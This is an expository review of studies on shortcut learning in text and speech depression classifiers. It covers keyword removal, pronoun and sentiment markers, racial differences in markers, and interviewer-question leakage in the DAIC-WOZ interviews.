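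Keywords matter more when a classifier has to tell one condition from another. In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) averaged the outputs of three transformers to sort Reddit posts into anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal ideation, with no healthy control class. They removed words from the test posts but not the training posts. Removing Reddit jargon such as "subreddit" and "throwaway" made no difference. When they also removed the names of conditions and related words such as "antipsychotics", which occurred in 45.4% of the posts, macro-F1 fell from 0.844 to 0.753.

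| Class | Test posts | F1, original | F1, names removed | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anxiety | 781 | 0.884 | 0.800 | −0.084 |
| Depression | 2,432 | 0.758 | 0.711 | −0.047 |
| Schizophrenia | 75 | 0.764 | 0.537 | −0.227 |
| Suicidal ideation | 19,092 | 0.969 | 0.965 | −0.004 |
| Macro-F1 | 22,380 | 0.844 | 0.753 | −0.091 |

Schizophrenia accounts for about 63% of the fall in the average, although it has only 75 test posts. The loss for depression is about half the fall in the average. The tiny loss for suicidal ideation isn't very reassuring, because that class makes up 85% of the test set. A program that labelled every post as suicidal ideation would get an F1 of 0.92 for that class.

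Boulila and colleagues also tested the models on the unaltered posts that never name a condition, which make up 54.6% of the test set, and macro-F1 was 0.792. They consider this the better estimate, since posts with words cut out are unlike anything in the training data. It suggests that macro-F1 drops by about 0.05 without the keywords, rather than 0.09. However, this compares different posts, and people who don't name their condition may also write more briefly or vaguely, which would make their posts harder to classify for other reasons. The score also isn't broken down by class, so a few schizophrenia posts could have changed the average considerably.

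Deleting single words often leaves their meaning in the surrounding text, as in the example of the doctor and the medication. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DepressionAgent*, therefore compared deleting words with deleting whole sentences. Their system assesses depression in YouTube vlogs using a general-purpose model, Qwen3-Omni. Separate prompts have the model describe the transcript, the voice and the picture, argue for and against depression, and settle disagreements. The system was not trained on depression labels. The researchers deleted text from the transcripts of about 885 available vlogs and left the audio and video unchanged.

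| Transcript | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 92.43% | 92.73% | 93.67% |
| Depression terms removed | 90.17% | 92.96% | 88.98% |
| Sentences with those terms removed | 86.89% | 92.89% | 82.65% |

The system missed about 6 of every 100 vlogs labelled as depressed with the full transcript, 11 without the depression terms and 17 without the sentences containing those terms. Accuracy fell by 5.5 points, while the number of misses nearly tripled. Precision hardly changed because correct flags and false alarms fell by similar proportions, about 12% and 14%. The removed sentences had apparently contributed to a similar share of each.

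Two features of the experiment make its result harder to interpret. Deleting sentences also shortens the transcript, and Zhu and colleagues report no comparison in which they deleted the same number of sentences at random. The deleted words also remained audible in the recording. This probably matters little, because the audio prompt covered only features such as pauses and vocal energy, and the system was only 57% accurate with audio alone.

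### Hiding words during training

A different approach is to make the classifier less dependent on keywords. In *Comparing Selective Masking Methods for Depression Detection in Social Media*, Pananookooln, Akaranee and Silpasuwanchai (2023) adapted BERT's training method. Ordinarily, a program hides about 15% of the tokens at random and adjusts the model to predict them from the surrounding words. The researchers instead hid the words that seemed most useful for recognising depression. Given "I've been seeing my ___ every week since the ___ got worse", the model can't rely on "therapist" or "anxiety". It has to learn how people write around such words, which should still help when the words are absent.

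The study compared seven ways of choosing which words to hide. One chose words at random, for comparison. Another used an existing list of 112 terms such as "antidepressant" and "psychotherapy". Two methods picked words whose frequency differed between depressed and control users. A fifth trained a neural network to find words sufficient for a correct classification. The last two used attention scores, the weights that BERT gives to words when it processes a text. One added up the scores over all correctly classified texts to produce a single list, and the other chose the top-scoring words in each text separately.

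The researchers also varied when the hiding took place. In one version, they trained BERT to fill the gaps in a large set of unlabelled posts before training it to classify. In the other, they trained it on both tasks at once and added a penalty for confident predictions when the keywords were visible but much of the context was hidden. The penalty directly targets the shortcut, since a model that relies on keywords alone would still be confident without the context.

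Pananookooln and colleagues selected 192 users whose depression appeared to be current from the Reddit users with self-reported diagnoses in the study by Yates and colleagues, and paired them with between 192 and 1,920 controls. Hiding chosen words generally gave a higher F1 than hiding random ones. Training the model to fill in the hidden words before training it to classify worked better in every case than training it to do both at once, even though only the combined version included the penalty. Adding up attention scores was the most reliable way to choose which words to hide across the different ratios of controls to depressed users. The two frequency-based methods were among the worst when there were ten controls for each depressed user.

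A higher F1 on held-out text from the same dataset doesn't show that a model relies less on keywords, because keywords also help classify that text. Yates and colleagues had already removed the most obvious keywords from this dataset by deleting diagnosed users' posts that named a mental disorder, but Pananookooln and colleagues point out that related words such as "therapy" remained. Most of the words they hid concerned social life, emotions, thinking and the body, so their method may have improved how the model uses this wider vocabulary without reducing its reliance on keywords. The test set also had only about 19 depressed users.

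On the same dataset, Yates and colleagues' own classifier had an F1 of 0.51 after the deletions. Some of the difficulty may have come from class imbalance, since there were almost 12 controls for every diagnosed user. Without a score for the same people with the deleted posts restored, we cannot tell how much came from removing keywords.

### Why a small drop doesn't prove understanding

A classifier whose accuracy barely changes after keyword removal may simply have learned other words, though researchers often conclude that it has learned something deeper. In the earlier example, one keyword gave an accuracy of 92.5% on its own. Suppose that "therapist", "dose" and "insomnia" each occur in 70% of depressed texts and 10% of controls, independently of one another within each group. With the keyword removed, a rule that flags any text containing at least two of these three words catches 78.4%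 of the depressed writers and wrongly flags 2.8% of the controls. Its accuracy is 87.8%, a drop of less than five points, even though it still only looks for words.

Jin and colleagues' Weibo classifier is a linear model built on word frequencies, so it cannot work out what writers are saying about their state. Deleting the keywords from depression community posts still lowered its score by only 0.004. Since such a model can pass this test, passing it doesn't show that a transformer understands the posts.

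Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Linguistic Nuances in Mental Health Text Classification Using Expressive Narrative Stories*, drew a stronger conclusion from a similar result. They trained several models to distinguish posts in r/AnxietyDepression from personal stories in forums such as r/AmItheAsshole, then removed ten common topic words and their variants from the test posts. The resulting accuracies were as follows:

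| Model | Original | Topic words removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| BERT | 95.9% | 95.3% |
| MentalBERT | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Naive Bayes | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| Logistic regression | 93.7% | 93.9% |

Removing the keywords lowered accuracy by 0.6 points for both BERT and MentalBERT, a version of BERT trained further on mental health posts. That is about 18 of the 3,070 test posts. Tang and colleagues still conclude that BERT captures deeper linguistic features while MentalBERT depends on topic words. They base this on p-values of 0.84 for BERT and below 0.01 for MentalBERT. A p-value measures how easily chance alone could produce a result, and even a very small change can be statistically significant if it is consistent enough. Removing the keywords hurt the two simple models in the table, which use only weighted word counts, no more than it hurt the transformers, and logistic regression improved slightly.

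The result also depends on which words are removed. In their example, Tang and colleagues delete "relationship" and "friend", which probably point towards the control forums more than towards depression. Removing words that favour each class may leave the balance between the classes roughly unchanged. Ten words are also very few, because a dataset in which people discuss their treatment will contain dozens of related terms, along with misspellings, drug names and slang that no list covers completely.

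Removing keywords would still leave surface cues that aren't words, such as the links in Hasan and Saquer's control posts and any differences in length or punctuation.

The labels are also a problem, because all the studies of written posts above used proxy labels, and deleting keywords from the text doesn't change who is labeled depressed. In Kelley and colleagues' Twitter study, the classifier could still predict who had used the keyword after the researchers deleted the days containing it, but using the keyword was a poor indicator of depression.

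### Why a large drop doesn't prove a shortcut

A steep fall in accuracy can come from the editing itself. "My doctor put me on in March" isn't normal English, and a model trained on intact sentences may handle it badly for reasons unrelated to depression. An early study can be used to estimate the size of this effect. In *Detection and Classification of mental illnesses on social media using RoBERTa*, Murarka, Radhakrishnan and Ravichandran (2020) trained a transformer to sort Reddit posts into depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder, ADHD, PTSD and "none". They then altered the test posts in several ways without retraining. They removed a condition's name only from posts in that condition's own forum, so a post from r/bipolar lost the word "bipolar" but kept "depressed".

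| Change to the test text | F1, posts | F1, titles |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Synonyms for about 10% of other words | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Condition's own name deleted | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Condition's own name replaced with "illness" | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Condition's own name replaced with another condition's | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Deleting "bipolar" removes the same information as replacing it with "illness", yet replacement lowered the F1 on posts by 0.07 more than deletion did. That extra loss must come from how the model reacts to the substitute. Swapping other words for synonyms, which should leave the meaning more or less intact, lowered F1 by 0.03. Only part of the fall from 0.86 to 0.75 can therefore be attributed to losing the keyword. The last row is the best evidence that the model relied on names, because a false name misled it much more often than a missing one. Murarka and colleagues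 note, however, that the model must also have used other parts of the text to get as many posts right as it did.

Removing the same number of random words from each post is a simple control for the damage done by editing. Boulila and colleagues used this control in a separate experiment on words that their three models weighted differently. Among 282 posts that all three models had classified correctly, the combined decision remained correct 98.3% of the time after five random words were removed, but only 81.2% of the time after removal of the five words whose weights differed most between models. Removing five words did little harm in itself, so most of the additional errors must depend on which words were removed. Boulila and colleagues add that the chosen words may have been the most informative ones, and that removing them also changes the context of the remaining words.

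Informative words can be legitimate evidence rather than shortcuts. Depressed mood is a core symptom, so deleting "depressed" from "I've felt depressed every day since June" removes a direct report of a symptom and its duration. A psychiatrist reading the edited sentence would do worse too. Similarly, when the task is to tell bipolar disorder from PTSD and the writer names the condition, that is the best evidence available, and a classifier should use it. The accuracy losses in the studies by Murarka, Boulila and their colleagues come from tasks of this kind and provide little evidence about how well the same models would separate depressed people from everyone else.

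In the vlog experiment, DepressionAgent had no training on depression labels, so it could not have learned from the benchmark which words go with which labels, although the underlying model may have picked up similar associations from its general training. The most likely explanation for its lower recall is that the deleted sentences contained real disclosures and many speakers gave little other evidence. Relying on disclosures is still a weakness if the aim is to find people who don't disclose, but it isn't a shortcut in the sense of a cue that works only in one dataset.

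The system also sometimes used such sentences wrongly. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of its reasoning found a case in which it had treated an educational statement about suicide risk as a description of the speaker's own experience. Keyword removal can't separate that error from a correct reading of a disclosure, because it deletes the sentence in both cases. It also can't show whether a classifier distinguishes "my antidepressants aren't working" from "my brother's antidepressants aren't working". Testing that requires keeping the keyword and changing the words around it.

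## Negative tone and word categories as stand-ins for depression

Deleting keywords leaves a text's tone and pronouns almost unchanged, and both differ somewhat between depressed people and others. Researchers noticed as early as 1981 that depressed people say "I" more often. Tone and pronouns are also surface cues, but unlike a forum's name or a link in a post, they have a plausible connection to depression, so it is harder to decide when a classifier should use them.

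### Scoring a sentence by hand

A word-category program compares each word in a text with the lists in its dictionary, then divides the number of matches in each category by the total number of words. *Linguistic features in depression* (Tølbøll, 2019) gives LIWC's first-person singular list as "I", "me", "mine", "my", "myself" and contractions such as "I'm". The ten-word sentence "I always feel worthless when my friends leave without me" contains three of these words, so it scores 30% in that category. It scores 10% for negative emotion because of "worthless". It also scores 10% for absolutist words, which leave no room for degrees, like "never" or "completely", because it contains "always".

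A sentiment score adds up word values instead of counting matches. The VADER lexicon contains 7,517 words and emoticons, each with the average of ten people's ratings from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), according to *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications* (Trotzek, Koitka and Friedrich, 2018). If "worthless" has a value of −2, "friends" +1 and the other words 0, the sum S is −1. VADER converts S to a score between −1 and +1 with the formula S / √(S² + 15), which here gives −0.25.

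The sentence scores as only mildly negative because "friends" cancels half the negative score of "worthless", even though the friends are leaving. VADER has rules for negation and for words such as "very", but it has none for whose feelings the sentence describes. "My brother always feels worthless when his friends leave without him" gets the same score. Some newer studies have a language model label each utterance as positive, neutral or negative. This takes more of the context into account but still rates only tone.

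### How much a single marker reveals

First-person pronouns are the most consistently reported language marker of depression, according to *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders*, which drew on 21 earlier reviews of mood disorders. The link is weak, however. *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use* (Edwards and Holtzman, 2017) combined 21 correlations, many of them unpublished, from 3,758 people and found an average correlation of 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.16). Pronoun use therefore accounts for about 1.7% of the variation in depression scores. If both measures are normally distributed, someone who uses "I" more than the median person has a 54% chance of having an above-median depression score.

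Tølbøll's estimates are somewhat higher. The table gives the difference between depressed people and controls in standard deviations (Cohen's d) and, from a separate group of studies, the correlation with depression severity. The middle column converts d into the chance that a randomly chosen depressed person differs from a randomly chosen control in the expected direction, again assuming normal distributions.

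| Marker | Difference (d) | Chance of expected direction | Correlation with severity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| More first-person singular pronouns | 0.44 | 62% | 0.19 |
| More negative-emotion words | 0.72 | 69% | 0.12 |
| Fewer positive-emotion words | −0.38 | 61% | −0.21 |

The figure of 0.72 is probably too high. It comes from only six studies, and the smaller ones found larger effects, which suggests that small studies that found no effect went unpublished.

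Early evidence linking absolutist words to depression came from comparing depression forums with other forums, but nobody had assessed the writers. In *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression*, Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues (2026) tested the link in 144 German-speaking participants whom they had interviewed with the SCID. Participants recorded themselves three times a day for two weeks, describing their mood and how they were coping with it. Absolutist words made up 2.12% of the words spoken by depressed participants and 1.60% of the words spoken by participants who had never been depressed, a difference of about one word in every 190. The most common absolutist word was "ganz", which can mean "whole" but also "quite", so some of the difference may reflect vagueness.

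Frequent use of "I" isn't specific to depression either. Tackman, Sbarra and colleagues pooled data from 4,754 people in six laboratories for *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language* (2019). The link between depression and saying "I" shrank substantially when they controlled for negative emotionality, a general tendency to feel distress, but the link between negative emotionality and saying "I" remained when they controlled for depression. They suggest treating "I" as a marker of general proneness to distress.

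Pronoun use may not indicate depression in every language. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* reports the usual pattern of emotion words in Korean speakers with bipolar disorder, but no significant link between pronouns and the severity of their depression. Korean speakers often leave out "I" when the subject is clear, which may have weakened the effect. The participants' existing diagnoses may also have weakened it.

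Combining many weak markers helps less than one might hope, as Kelley and colleagues found when they combined LIWC categories in their Twitter study.

### The subject matters more than the symptoms

A text's topic usually affects its tone more than the writer's depression does. Tuck, Zhu and Thompson (2026), in *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives*, randomly assigned students to write for three minutes about either the saddest or the happiest experience they could think of while matching music played. They analysed 457 of the texts with LIWC and compared the results with the students' scores on a scale of depressive symptoms.

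| | Happy memory | Sad memory |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average negative tone | 0.78 | 3.78 |
| Correlation of negative tone with symptoms | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Average use of "I" | 8.26 | 10.54 |
| Correlation of "I" with symptoms | −0.05 | 0.15 |

Changing the topic from a happy memory to a sad one changed negative tone by 3 points. Among students who wrote about a sad memory, an increase of one standard deviation in symptoms was associated with an increase of about 0.4 points in negative tone, roughly an eighth of the topic's effect. Among those who wrote about a happy memory, neither tone nor pronouns had a detectable link to symptoms. The evidence that the links differ between the two conditions is modest (p = 0.036 for tone and 0.037 for pronouns), and most students have milder symptoms than patients. But Tuck and colleagues point out that people often choose to post about good things on social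 media, so markers that appear only when people write about bad experiences will miss depressed people who don't write about them.

*Me, myself, and I*, an older study, found a similar pattern in spoken memories. However, pronoun use in negative memories correlated with depressive symptoms at 0.58 among people without depression, but at −0.03 among patients with major depression. In positive memories, it did not correlate significantly with symptoms in either group. Even where pronoun use helps separate patients from others, it may not indicate which patients are more severely ill.

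If the two classes in a dataset cover different topics, a weak marker can look strong. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (Utsa, 2026) trained a linear model to separate posts in anxiety forums from posts in general forums such as r/AskReddit and r/CasualConversation. With 13 simple features, the model reached an F1 of 89.3% on posts by people who were not in the training data. Removing all six sentiment features lowered the F1 by only 0.65 points, and a model using only two counts of first-person pronouns reached 87.0%.

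Utsa concludes that the model detects self-focused attention, a psychological feature of anxiety. A simpler explanation is that people in an anxiety forum describe their own lives, while many posts in r/AskReddit are questions to strangers. Depression forums seem to have the same problem, since Hasan and Saquer's mental health and control posts show a threefold gap in pronouns. Pronoun use barely beats chance as a marker when researchers measure people's symptoms, so the choice of forums probably contributes to the model's accuracy.

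### Giving depressed voices cheerful words

The DAIC-WOZ interviews should be less vulnerable to differences in topic, because everyone talks to the same virtual interviewer. In *DepFlow*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still found a link between tone and depression label in these interviews, and tried to remove it. They used the language model DeepSeek R1 to classify the tone of 9,234 participant utterances in the training set.

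| Speakers | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Healthy | 35.2% | 34.6% | 30.2% |
| Depressed | 30.0% | 33.8% | 36.2% |

Negative tone is only weakly associated with depression in these data, although Li and colleagues describe the link as strong. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, is 0.06, and a rule that treated every negative utterance as a sign of depression would have a balanced accuracy of 53%. A chi-square test makes chance an unlikely explanation for the link (χ² = 38.03, p < 10⁻⁸), but with thousands of utterances even a weak link produces a small p-value. The test also treats utterances by the same person as independent.

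A whole interview contains more information than a single utterance. The training set has about 86 utterances per person. If everyone within each group were equally inclined to speak negatively, the share of negative utterances would rank a depressed speaker above a healthy one about 80% of the time. People vary in temperament, so the real figure is probably lower, but tone could still help a classifier somewhat.

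To break the link, Li and colleagues built a speech synthesiser that controls how depressed a voice sounds separately from the words. They trained a neural network to summarise each recording in 32 numbers that predict the speaker's PHQ-8 severity, and penalised it for retaining information about the speaker's identity or the speech sounds. A text-to-speech model then combined those numbers with a sentence and a particular person's voice. They averaged the numbers for people in each of five severity bands to create a scale for setting the severity of the synthetic speech. The 32 numbers predict depression only roughly, with an AUC of 0.69.

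Li and colleagues used the synthesiser to make new training examples of positive or neutral sentences from the transcripts, spoken in depressed participants' voices with their depressive qualities kept. They also generated mostly positive speech for healthy participants. With the original recordings, this made 5,760 utterances, half from each group. They then trained three existing audio-only detectors with and without the synthetic speech and tested them on 47 real interviews.

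| Detector | Macro-F1 | Relative gain | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DepAudioNet | 0.482 → 0.526 | 9% | 0.35 → 0.42 | 0.51 → 0.55 |
| NUSD | 0.514 → 0.577 | 12% | 0.30 → 0.47 | 0.52 → 0.58 |
| HAREN-CTC | 0.525 → 0.551 | 5% | 0.39 → 0.40 | 0.53 → 0.55 |

The gains of 9%, 12% and 5% are relative and correspond to 0.044, 0.063 and 0.026 in macro-F1. Li and colleagues report a spread of similar size for the individual scores, between 0.023 and 0.046. All three detectors still missed more than half of the depressed participants. Before the change, their balanced accuracy was barely above the 0.50 expected from guessing. This counts against the claim that they were exploiting a powerful shortcut, which should have produced high scores because the test interviews come from the same dataset.

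It's also unclear why the synthetic speech helped. When Li and colleagues used ordinary voice cloning for the same kind of pairing, macro-F1 fell for all three detectors, to 0.459, 0.485 and 0.510. Cheerful words were therefore not enough by themselves, and the researchers attribute the gains to the depressive qualities of the voices. But they don't report results for the same depressed voices speaking the usual mix of positive and negative sentences, so the gains could come mostly from adding depressed voices, not from weakening the link between tone and label. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have no causal proof. They also didn't test the detectors on people known to conceal their depression, the group that motivated the project.

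The method doesn't transfer directly to text, because it relies on the voice to carry evidence of depression when the words do not. If researchers replaced a depressed writer's sentences with cheerful ones from someone else, no evidence of depression would remain, and a classifier would learn to call cheerful sentences depressed. A version for text would have to change the tone but keep the symptoms, as in "Haven't slept properly in weeks, but at least I'm catching up on TV!" The gap in tone does carry over to text. Li and colleagues measured it in the words, so a text classifier trained on these interviews could use it, along with other cues such as the interviewer's prompts.

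### The same markers in Black and White Facebook users

The markers also depend on who is writing. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, recruited 868 people in the United States, half Black and half White, matched by age and gender. Participants completed the PHQ-9 and shared their Facebook posts. White participants with higher depression scores used "I" more, but the study found no such link among Black participants, even though they used "I" more overall and varied about as much in how often they used it.

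Rai and colleagues grouped words that tend to occur together into topics and found 23 negative topics that were linked to depression in the whole sample. For five of them, including self-criticism, worthlessness and despair, the link held only for White participants. For the other 18, the link did not differ significantly by race.

An ordinary classifier could produce such results because it had too little training data from Black users, so the researchers trained separate models on similar amounts of text from each group. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual PHQ-9 scores.

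| Features | Training posts | White test group | Black test group |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Words, LIWC categories and topics | White users | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Words, LIWC categories and topics | Black users | 0.204 | 0.126 |
| BERT representations | White users | 0.347 | 0.104 |
| BERT representations | Black users | 0.161 | 0.058 |

Training on Black users' posts did not fix the problem, and it gave slightly lower correlations for Black users than training on White users' posts did. At best, the predictions explained about 15% of the variation in White users' scores and 2% in Black users' scores.

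Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in features they didn't examine. Others dispute the first explanation. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argues that people guard against judgement on Facebook because it is public, and that Black users may have additional reasons to keep their distress for private conversations. Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, notes that Rai and colleagues used BERT without fine-tuning it, which usually gives worse results. Wang also finds it odd that the models trained on Black users' posts worked better for White users than for Black users, since models normally do best on the kind of data they were trained on.

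One possible explanation for that puzzle is that the Black participants' data contained less usable signal, so even a poorly trained model did better on the White test group. The problem could lie in the questionnaire as well as the posts. In Gupta's *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts*, the psychologist Ryan Boyd, who was not involved in the study, points to growing evidence that standard depression questionnaires work less well for some groups, such as Black men. If so, the markers appear to fail partly because the questionnaire used to test them is less accurate for those groups. Either way, someone deploying a classifier cannot safely assume that markers validated mainly on White users will work for everyone, or that adding more varied training data will fix them.

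### Is negative tone evidence or a shortcut?

Negative tone doesn't predict the depression label in every dataset. Trotzek and colleagues studied posts by 135 Reddit users who had reported a depression diagnosis and 752 random controls, from a dataset for testing early detection of depression. They averaged scores from LIWC, VADER and two other emotion lexicons over each person's messages and found no relevant correlation with the label. The depressed group expressed slightly more emotion of every kind, including positive emotion. They therefore left sentiment out of their final models.

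This is good evidence that classifiers don't always rely on negative tone, but it doesn't show that tone is unrelated to depression. Trotzek and colleagues attribute the result to the control group, many of whose messages were news headlines or single words. In the training data, 31% of control messages were links or bare titles, compared with 9% of messages from depressed users. Emotion of any kind was therefore more common among people who wrote full sentences. The time of a user's latest post was a much easier cue, enough on its own for an F1 of 0.78, because the organisers had chosen controls who had posted recently. Trotzek and colleagues discarded the timestamps and reported the problem.

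Classifiers have good reason to use negative tone because, like the word "depressed", it can reflect a core symptom. Tone can be very informative when people are asked directly about their mood. In Bauer and colleagues' recordings, which began with the question "How are you feeling at the moment?", depressed participants averaged 19.7 recordings with a negative tone, while those who had never been depressed averaged 5.3. This gap is far larger than the one for absolutist words.

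In *Climate and Weather*, Wu, Wu and Yu (2022) trained a model to recognise sentiment in YouTube film reviews, then used its internal features to detect depression in the DAIC-WOZ interviews. The average F1 was 0.77, compared with 0.60 for a model trained directly on the interview text and 0.61 for one trained on the audio. The title compares depression to climate and emotions to weather, because one day's temperature is weak evidence about a climate but many days together are informative. They also found depressed participants who laughed and sounded relaxed, so the emotions people show can be misleading.

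The results of Wu and colleagues can't show whether tone was evidence of depression or a shortcut. The team selected the best emotion features and reported the scores on the same 35 interviews, so the scores are probably too high. More importantly, tone correlates with the label in DAIC-WOZ, so it would improve the score there in either case.

A legitimate correlate of depression becomes a shortcut when a model gives it more weight than it deserves among the people being screened. In Bauer and colleagues' diaries, negative recordings were about 3.7 times as common among depressed participants as among those who had never been depressed. In DAIC-WOZ, negative utterances were only 1.2 times as common. Suppose a model learns the ratio from the diaries and then screens a group that talks like the DAIC-WOZ participants and in which 10% are depressed. After one negative utterance, it estimates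 the probability of depression at 29%, when the DAIC-WOZ ratio supports only 12%.

The opposite error, underestimating depression, is worse for people who sound fine. A model using the diary figures multiplies the odds of depression by about 0.58 for each utterance without a negative tone, but the correct factor on the interview figures is 0.91. If the model treats utterances as independent, five without a negative tone lower its estimate from 10% to 0.7%, when the estimate should be 6.6% on the interview figures. The model has learned a real association between tone and a symptom of depression, but it treats a few ordinary remarks as strong evidence that someone is well.

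## Clinical interviews: when the questions give the answer away

In the DAIC-WOZ interviews, depressed participants sounded only slightly more negative than the others, yet text classifiers have reached published F1 scores as high as 0.90. The interviewers' questions partly explain these scores. Interviewers react to what they hear, so their questions reveal a good deal about the answers.

### Ellie's 191 lines

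*The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (Gratch, Artstein and colleagues, 2014) introduced the corpus to which DAIC-WOZ belongs. Its participants were US military veterans and members of the public from the Los Angeles area. They talked to Ellie, an animated interviewer on a screen. Hidden human operators controlled her, which is why the name includes "WOZ", short for "Wizard of Oz".

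According to *SimSensei Kiosk* (DeVault, Artstein and colleagues, 2014), one operator chose Ellie's words and another chose her nods and facial expressions. The first selected from 191 fixed utterances, including 87 interview questions, such as "what are you like when you don't get enough sleep?", and 26 prompts to say more. Most of the rest showed that Ellie was listening or sympathetic, for example "uh huh", "that's great" and "i'm sorry".

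Participants completed the PHQ-8 before the interview, and 57 of the 189 (30.2%) scored 10 or more. The label is therefore a self-report that no clinician checked. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) excludes ten sessions for problems such as transcripts not aligned with the audio, missing interviewer lines and a label that contradicts the PHQ-8 score.

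The official split has 107 interviews for training, 35 for development and 47 for testing. Competition organisers withheld the test labels, so many published results come from the 35 development interviews. A larger version, E-DAIC, adds 86 interviews in which software controlled Ellie without human help, for a total of 275.

### How a question comes to depend on the answer

Ellie's operators could choose when to ask for more. According to DeVault and colleagues, the operators seemed to use what a participant's replies implied to judge when a prompt would lead the participant to disclose more.

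The automated Ellie follows explicit rules, so it is easier to see how its lines depend on the participant's answers. In one example, Ellie asks "How have you been feeling lately?" and the participant replies "Not good at all". Because the reply lasts less than four seconds, Ellie follows up with "Can you tell me about that?" The participant then talks about leaving prison and regretting past decisions. A program using a sentiment dictionary scores those words as negative, which triggers "I'm sorry". Someone who read only Ellie's lines could work out that the participant had first said little and then something sad, and a classifier can pick up the participant's tone from those lines in the same way.

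Questions that follow only a particular answer can reveal even more. Suppose the interviewer asks everyone "Have you been diagnosed with depression?" and asks "How long ago were you diagnosed?" only after a yes. The first question reveals nothing because everyone gets it. If 70% of participants who screen positive have ever been diagnosed, compared with 20% of the rest, the presence of the second question multiplies the odds of a positive screen by 0.70 / 0.20, or 3.5, which raises the probability from 30% to 60%. Its absence lowers the probability to 14%.

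### Classifying people from Ellie's lines alone

Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, tested whether classifiers could exploit these questions. They used LongBERT, a transformer for long documents, and a graph network that links interviews to the words in them and gives each word a probability of belonging to the depressed group. They trained one version of each model on the participants' words and another on Ellie's. They also combined the two versions by flagging a participant only when both did.

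The evaluation set was the 35 development interviews, 12 with depressed participants and 23 with controls. With so few people, the F1 scores for the two classes are enough to work out how many decisions were correct:

| Text used | LongBERT macro-F1 | Correct | Graph network macro-F1 | Correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Participant only | 0.72 | 26 of 35 | 0.85 | 30 of 35 |
| Ellie only | 0.84 | 30 of 35 | 0.88 | 31 of 35 |
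| Both versions must flag | 0.79 | 29 of 35 | 0.90 | 32 of 35 |

Ellie's lines were at least as useful as the participants' own words, even though they contained only 232 different words in the training interviews, compared with 5,858 for the participants. Burdisso and colleagues deliberately exploited the interviewer's lines to reach a combined score of 0.90, the highest yet for text alone on this dataset.

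LongBERT classified four more interviews correctly with Ellie's lines than with the participants', while the graph network classified only one more. The researchers also tried 100 combinations of settings for each model and seem to have chosen the best on the same 35 interviews they used for the reported scores, so all the scores are probably too high.

Where the useful text appears in the interview is better evidence of a shortcut. LongBERT scored 0.84 with only the second half of Ellie's lines, as high as with all of them, but 0.60 with only the first half. Ellie asks most of her questions about past mental health problems in the second half. The scores for the two halves of the participants' words were much closer, at 0.67 and 0.73.

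One interview shows how the shortcut works. The participant said they were diagnosed with depression at about ten and had not gone to therapy since their teens. The graph network based its decision on four of Ellie's questions, all from this part of the conversation. They did not include "Have you been diagnosed with depression?", presumably because Ellie also asks it of people who answer no. The follow-ups show that the participant had a diagnosis, but it dated from childhood, whereas the PHQ-8 covers the previous two weeks.

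### The same test on other interviews

Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, repeated the comparison on E-DAIC and on ANDROIDS, a set of interviews with 116 Italian speakers, 64 of whom clinicians had diagnosed with depression. They used a similar transformer, Longformer, and the same kind of graph network. They also reported results on test interviews that had played no part in choosing the settings. The scores are macro-F1:

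| Interviews | Longformer, participant | Longformer, interviewer | Graph network, participant | Graph network, interviewer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ANDROIDS, cross-validation | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| E-DAIC, development | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Interviewers in ANDROIDS were told to say as little as possible, yet models using only their words identified nearly every patient. Earlier systems that used both speakers' words scored 0.92 and 0.93, lower than either interviewer-only model. Watawana and colleagues did not train a combined model of their own.

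The evidence from DAIC-WOZ is weaker than it was in 2024. The transformer's score on Ellie's lines fell from 0.84 to 0.73 on the same 35 interviews, and the advantage of using her lines over the participants' words shrank to a single interview. On the test interviews, the transformer did much worse with Ellie's lines than with the participants'. The graph network still had a slightly higher macro-F1 with Ellie's lines, but its F1 for the depressed class was slightly lower (0.54 against 0.56).

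The E-DAIC test results are also mixed. Longformer scored higher with the interviewer's words (0.56) than with the participants' (0.40), but the graph network's depressed-class F1 was higher with the participants' words (0.47) than with the interviewer's (0.33). E-DAIC isn't a fully independent check, because 189 of its 275 interviews come from DAIC-WOZ.

The models relied on different questions in different corpora. In the two American datasets, the graph network focused on "How do you cope with that?", "Do you still go to therapy?" and "Do you feel therapy is useful?" In one E-DAIC interview, a control participant answers no to "Do you still go to therapy?", and the next question is "why did you stop". The questions a participant is asked therefore depend on whether they are in treatment.

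In ANDROIDS, the network picked out questions about family, work and the past week. It is less clear why these would identify patients, since an interviewer could ask anyone the same questions. The interviewers may have known which participants were patients and spoken to them differently.

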